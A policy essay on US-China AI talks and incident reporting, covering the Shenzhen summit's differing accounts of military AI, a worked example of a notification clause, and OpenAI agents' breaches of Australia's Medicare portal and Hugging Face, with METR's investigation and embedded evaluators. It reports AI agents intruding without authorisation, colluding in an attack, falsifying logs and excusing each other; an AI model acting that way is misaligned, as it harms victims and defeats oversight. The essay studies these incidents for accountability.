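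Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also spoke of alerts about serious incidents involving a nation's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That wording is narrower than the September texts, which refer to AI incidents without saying whose models are involved.

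### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the military use of AI.

| | American account | Chinese account |
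|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| Main point | Humans must be involved | AI must always remain under human control |
| Source | Bessent's television interview | The official summary of the meeting |

Bessent's wording varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

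The two accounts describe different promises. Navies have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile because a human would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would seem to forbid that, while a rule about launching major operations would not. Under the second rule, a general could approve an attack and let a swarm of drones choose the targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech comparison of the two accounts, also raises the question of whether a commander must confirm every strike or need only approve the whole operation.

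The Chinese wording is also vague. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency as saying "security risks". Both are presumably translations of *anquan*, which can mean either, so the difference may exist only in English.

Beijing may have accepted the military rule in private and preferred the general phrase in public. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment. He had a reason to claim a success, since the summit produced no major trade agreement. Trump's comments give Bessent's account some support. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate rules (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), but he did not set out the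 military rule either.

The military promise made in Shenzhen seems weaker than the nuclear promise made in Lima, which both governments put in writing in 2024. No written statement after Shenzhen included the military promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Until Beijing confirms it, other governments should treat it as an American account of a conversation.

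Both countries' armed forces would also have to turn the promise into orders, and both are trying to use AI to act faster. On 30 September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster. No account of the AI talks names a defence official on either side.

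It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of a separate AI dialogue and said that officials were preparing its agenda and participant list through the trade channel. No public account of such a meeting seems to have appeared by the end of the month. Perhaps the officials met quietly, postponed the session or counted Shenzhen as the exchange.

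By contrast, a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November under the new US-China Board of Trade, and the Chinese commerce ministry described the talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The presidents had agreed to create the board at the May summit that also produced the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

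### Why the Treasury leads

Bessent leads the American side because he already runs the trade talks with He Lifeng, although his department has no AI institute and did not lead in Geneva. This arrangement helps because the two men meet often, they can take a question straight to their presidents, and their staffs know how to prepare a summit. A channel that governments use is valuable, since the one between the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry lapsed after one round.

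The arrangement also ties AI to trade. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January. If the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue could stop too. Officials might also be tempted to exchange information about a dangerous incident for lower tariffs.

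Bessent is also poorly placed to ask China for candour, because in the CNBC interview he called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. After that, a Chinese official would expect the United States to use any incident report from China to argue for stricter controls.

Technical knowledge is the larger gap. China named the agencies that supported its diplomats in Geneva, but neither government has publicly named the engineers or evaluators supporting its side in 2026. The obvious American candidates work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The Treasury can borrow evaluators from the center, but it would need the cooperation of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip controls, although he played them down after Shenzhen. He Lifeng could call on the industry ministry or on members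 of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in AI safety discussions abroad.

A trade official can negotiate the principle of an incident channel, but the channel also needs other people who can recognise an incident. Its operation will show whether such people are involved.

### A clause worked through

Suppose the negotiators began with this clause. It is invented, as are the cases used below to test it.

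> Each Party shall notify the other Party of any serious AI incident within 24 hours.

Most officials could agree to that sentence in an afternoon. They would then discover that they had agreed to different things.

Two analysts differ on which AI incidents would count as serious. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

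| Invented case | Unauthorised access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads files on a foreign hospital's network but changes nothing | Report | No report |
| An agent shuts that network down for six hours | Report | Report |
| An AI trading system that has permission to use a foreign exchange causes a crash | No report | Report |
| A model escapes its test environment but stays inside its developer's network | No report | No report |

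The access test would catch an intrusion before anyone knows whether it will do damage. But agents visit enormous numbers of websites, and duty officers would soon stop reading reports about trivial visits. Negotiators could limit that test to hospitals, utilities, banks and government networks, and use the harm test for everything else. The clause would still not cover the last case. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would count unexpected behaviour during research as a possible incident, but no company will readily tell a foreign government about a failure that never left its own network.

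Sisson's other category is deliberate attacks that use AI. Negotiators would need to exempt these attacks, because no intelligence service will announce its own operations and a clause that covered them would be broken from the first day. But a government could then pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A company's logs would help, but the agents that attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to falsify their logs.

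Chinese-language reports on the channel use at least three terms. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) uses "AI-related incidents" (人工智能相关事件). Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) uses "*anquan* incidents in the field of AI", a term that could cover politically sensitive content. United Daily News uses "major emergencies" (重大突發事件). Chinese emergency law uses *zhongda* ("major") for the second-highest of four grades, so a translator who chose it for "serious" might introduce a domestic scale that the Americans had never discussed.

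The deadline is ambiguous too, because the invented clause does not say when the 24 hours begin. About a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. If the 24 hours had begun with the attack, the American government would have missed the deadline before anyone knew there was something to report. If they begin when a government learns of an incident, it can avoid the duty to report by not asking its companies.

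Triolo thinks domestic reporting must come first, but existing rules are a poor basis for it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents give network operators only a few hours to report, but may not cover a model that misbehaves without causing a network incident. If governments had to report to each other within 24 hours, each would need to set a shorter deadline for its companies, perhaps 12 hours from discovery.

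Which company has to report also matters. Bessent spoke of each nation's own models, which suggests that the developer's country would be responsible for reporting. That works for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. If a user in Texas ran a Chinese model that broke into an American bank, its developer in Beijing would probably not know. Requiring the system's operator to report would be fairer and easier to carry out, though China could also use that rule to avoid questions about the safety of models it lets others copy.

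The technical staff that Triolo expects the channel to need would have to be on duty at all hours, because a trade official who receives a message at three in the morning cannot tell whether to disconnect a hospital or wait for more facts. Staffing the channel would be expensive. Keeping one person at a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for leave, so keeping both a linguist and an engineer on duty would take at least ten.

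The State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre already has watch officers on duty day and night, although Chinese is not among its listed languages. It could send and receive the forms while engineers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation remained on call. In China, the internet regulator might be a better choice than CnAISDA, because companies already report cybersecurity incidents to it and must answer its questions. As early as 2024, China-US Focus questioned the value of an AI hotline because China had not always used earlier crisis channels. For example, China declined a call after the balloon incident.

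The government receiving a report needs to know which systems are affected, whether the agent is still active and how to recognise and block it, but not the model's files, its training methods or the name of every victim. Weaknesses in widely used software are harder to report, because describing one would help the other country protect its hospitals but also help its hackers attack hospitals in other countries. The sender could describe the traffic to block in the first message and the weakness once engineers had repaired it. Both governments would also have to promise not to publish a report or use it to justify sanctions without the sender's consent. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

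A second draft, also invented, might read:

> A Party shall notify the other Party within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated by a person or company under its jurisdiction, and not acting on the notifying Party's orders, has entered or seriously disrupted a hospital, power, water, financial or government network in the other country. Each Party shall require its companies to report such events to it within 12 hours of discovering them.

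This version is three times as hard to agree on and leaves out the trading system that caused a crash while acting with permission. It would still depend on good faith, because only the sender knows what orders it gave. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a government that fails to report, but neither country is likely to accept a judge. In practice, the other side would respond by no longer sending its own reports, which would worry a government only if those reports had been useful.

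## AI companies, outside investigators and governments after the 2026 agent incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. In practice OpenAI decided whom to tell, when and in what form. A rule requiring companies to report intrusions within 12 hours would have given Australia much earlier notice.

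### An email to a public inbox

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. At 2.42 am, an email from OpenAI arrived at an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tips from the public about security weaknesses. OpenAI's security team explained that a model had found a way to give the server instructions without an account or password, and had read parts of internal files. The team had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and offered a briefing.

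Agency staff found the email the next afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and treated it like any other tip about a faulty website. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening.

| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of past agent runs |
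| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff | The daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency | An alert after staff confirmed the weakness |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | A briefing from the agency's security chief |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other ministers | Gallagher's team |
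| 24 September | The public | A press conference in New York |

The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, and the prime minister's office heard of it 92 days later. OpenAI did not email the Australian government until 83 days after the breach, at least 29 days after learning of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He was right, but his own officials took nine days after the email to tell his office.

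The form of the message probably explains much of the second delay. Security researchers send reports like this to government inboxes all the time, and the staff who read them are there to check whether a weakness is real, not to consider what it means that a foreign company's AI system broke into a government server. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which exists partly to consider such questions, heard nothing until 19 September. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, had not involved the institute when one of Gallagher's staff texted him that afternoon to ask whether he had, since "we will get asked when they were advised".

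OpenAI's security team wrote to an inbox, even though the company had people in Australia who could have reached a minister's office. When the Signals Directorate later wanted more context, on 16 September, it contacted the company's Australian team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that colleagues saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

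Australian officials wanted both facts from OpenAI and control over publicity. On 18 September an adviser saw news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and would publish some further cases within six business days. McDonald said he would ask the company to agree to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual consent. His staff were also searching the agency's logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI had not reported. This was sensible, because a victim's logs are the only record that the developer does not control.

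### What changed after Medicare

Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Companies have a reason to wait, since an early report may be wrong and cause alarm. But the four-week wait left a known vulnerability open in a government server, and the agency closed it within hours of confirming it.

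OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when it has only partial information, and to inform several parts of a government. It told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is an improvement, although OpenAI gave that notice the week before the hearing, when it had a strong reason to act quickly. The company is also reviewing agent runs back to November 2025 and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents.

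The Australian government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform. It is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting law would need to name the office that receives the reports and require someone to be on duty there, because a company could otherwise meet the deadline with another email sent at 2.42 am, when there may be nobody to read it.

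An agreement between governments might not have covered Services Australia's incident, which the agency had rated as low impact. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the notification system Washington and Beijing discussed in September was for AI incidents that rise to a national security level.

### Three researchers at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). So for several days neither company could have told a government which developer was responsible.

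On 28 July METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of such incidents. It said the researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI and METR agreed on an investigation the next day, and the researchers started that evening. They could probably move this quickly because they already knew each other from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside four companies, including OpenAI.

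METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI invited them for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for any such case. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

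The researchers read messages that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR got less than it had asked for the day before.

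The researchers' first data set contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained in a draft that it was incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected more or less automatically, some of which they already had. They then drew 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and estimated from the results that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Other investigators who receive documents from an interested party can use the same method if they have a second record to sample from.

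The investigators had trouble understanding the agents, which wrote in English but used code words such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned". Wijk said the team felt conversational in the agents' jargon only by the end, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Cotra said the team learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. There was too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. It often accepted the agents' excuses. Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output.

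OpenAI and METR published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and METR's to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text except a broad description of the terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, which is valuable given these terms, but readers have to trust METR on that.

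Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was among the critics of the investigation, although his own chief scientist had taken part in it. He said it covered a small part of what had happened, and that the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent. The investigation can be both limited in scope and an important precedent, since no AI company had previously given outsiders this much material on a live incident.

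### What companies and governments each have to believe

A company that opens its logs to outside investigators has to believe that they will keep its trade secrets and can understand the logs. METR could offer OpenAI both assurances. Governments worry instead about whether the investigators would have found bad news and been free to report it.

METR's report gives some reassurance on this point. The researchers published embarrassing findings, including that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They also listed what they could not examine. But a foreign ministry would be right to take seriously the warning in a footnote about METR's need for good relations with companies. In it, the researchers say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls about drafting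 and redactions. It was honest of them to disclose this, and they stand by their conclusions.

Investigators who refuse fees remove one source of pressure, but they still depend on the company for access. A third-party body would be more credible if someone other than the company under investigation appointed it and set its questions. It also needs a guaranteed right to return for more data. OpenAI's second and third invitations greatly improved the report, but the company could have chosen not to send them.

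Investigators should also compare the company's records with the victim's. METR did a little of this when it found that the transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the agents. In Australia, the agency's server logs could show which files the agent opened, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show what the agent was trying to do. An investigator with both records could give the Australian government and OpenAI an independent account of the incident.

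Secrecy is harder to settle. Information that companies guard as intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. A public report therefore has to leave out some evidence that a government would want. The investigators could give the full version to a cleared official, such as someone at an AI institute, and publish a version that marks each omission. The company would have to let a government read its secrets. A foreign government would still have to trust the official's word or negotiate access for its own institute.

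Air accident investigation shows that a stricter arrangement is possible. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence and writes its own reports, even though it relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted OpenAI to grant that level of access voluntarily, or a law to require it if it did not. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out in The Indian Express that outsiders can already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

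### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

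The terms published since then differ a good deal. OpenAI had already tested an embedded review during the summer, as The Straits Times describes in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic announced its terms for METR in October.

| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Embedded pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Three | Two | Six |
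| Time | Six days on site | 21 July to 11 August | From October |
| Access | Logs and transcripts supplied by OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Publication | Full report, after redactions | Broad summary only | METR's own reports, without a veto |
| Redactions | Described in agreed wording | Evaluators may not disclose them | Limited to set categories, and METR may dispute them publicly |

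Anthropic's terms are clearly the best of the three for outside readers. They keep customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models off limits, but METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought much more control over publication. METR used its bargaining position well. A company that has publicly promised independent scrutiny would find it awkward if the best-known evaluator withdrew over the terms.

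OpenAI's pilot does much worse on publication, because METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but could publish only a summary. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the repairs. They expect more openness next time.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a further difficulty. METR's *Featured Research* page confirms that it takes no fees, but Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Punto Informatico's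 *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that own its shares or receive its funding, so it is hard to see how Accenture would qualify.

Anthropic is sorting evaluators into three tiers. METR is the only one in the top tier so far, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A diplomat who reads that "independent evaluators" have examined a model should therefore ask which tier they were in. The companies still choose the evaluators in every tier, and the published terms mention no government office that would receive the unredacted findings, so the arrangement meets a company's needs more fully than a state's.

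### Company envoys and the Security Council

AI companies now send representatives abroad much as states do. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, who could answer questions about agent transcripts, appeared with Jeff Bleich, the company's "special envoy". Bleich is a former American ambassador to Australia and knew the Australian government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon. The Straits Times took Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI wanted to repair relations, much as foreign ministries interpret the rank of a visiting delegation, but noted that Altman would have drawn more attention.

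Two weeks earlier, on 23 September, Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the scientist Yoshua Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency, had called the meeting. The executives could speak but not vote. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman said that the most important decisions could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone". That same week, also in New York, Albanese revealed information that one of those labs had failed to give him.

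Delangue spoke for Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, and wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. In dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he also argues that unequal access to powerful AI is the biggest danger and that open-source models are an important remedy. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing such models. He may still be right, but his argument shows how easily people can draw lessons from an incident that favor their own products.

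Critics can say the same of the other two. A company that helps to write the rules can favour ones that it already meets and that smaller rivals cannot afford. Warnings about a technology's enormous power also advertise it. At the Sydney hearing, the companies faced questions about safety from a government whose copyright law they wanted relaxed. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, however, told the Council that the industry's leaders were right to say that preventing disasters could not be left to them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. His argument has some force because a company gains little from admitting that it cannot be trusted to act alone.

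The companies' best defence is that only they hold the facts. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI says it is using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could run such a search even if they had the records. The UN's scientific panel could draw conclusions from the Hugging Face attack only because the companies and METR had published accounts of it.

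This argument strongly supports hearing the companies as witnesses and requiring them to disclose what they know, but it gives less support to letting them help decide the rules, since witnesses do not normally draft laws. Governments can also reduce their dependence on the companies. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator at the Council but urged governments to develop their own expertise. In-house experts would have helped Services Australia recognise the email's importance sooner, though they would still have had to ask OpenAI what its agent had been trying to do.
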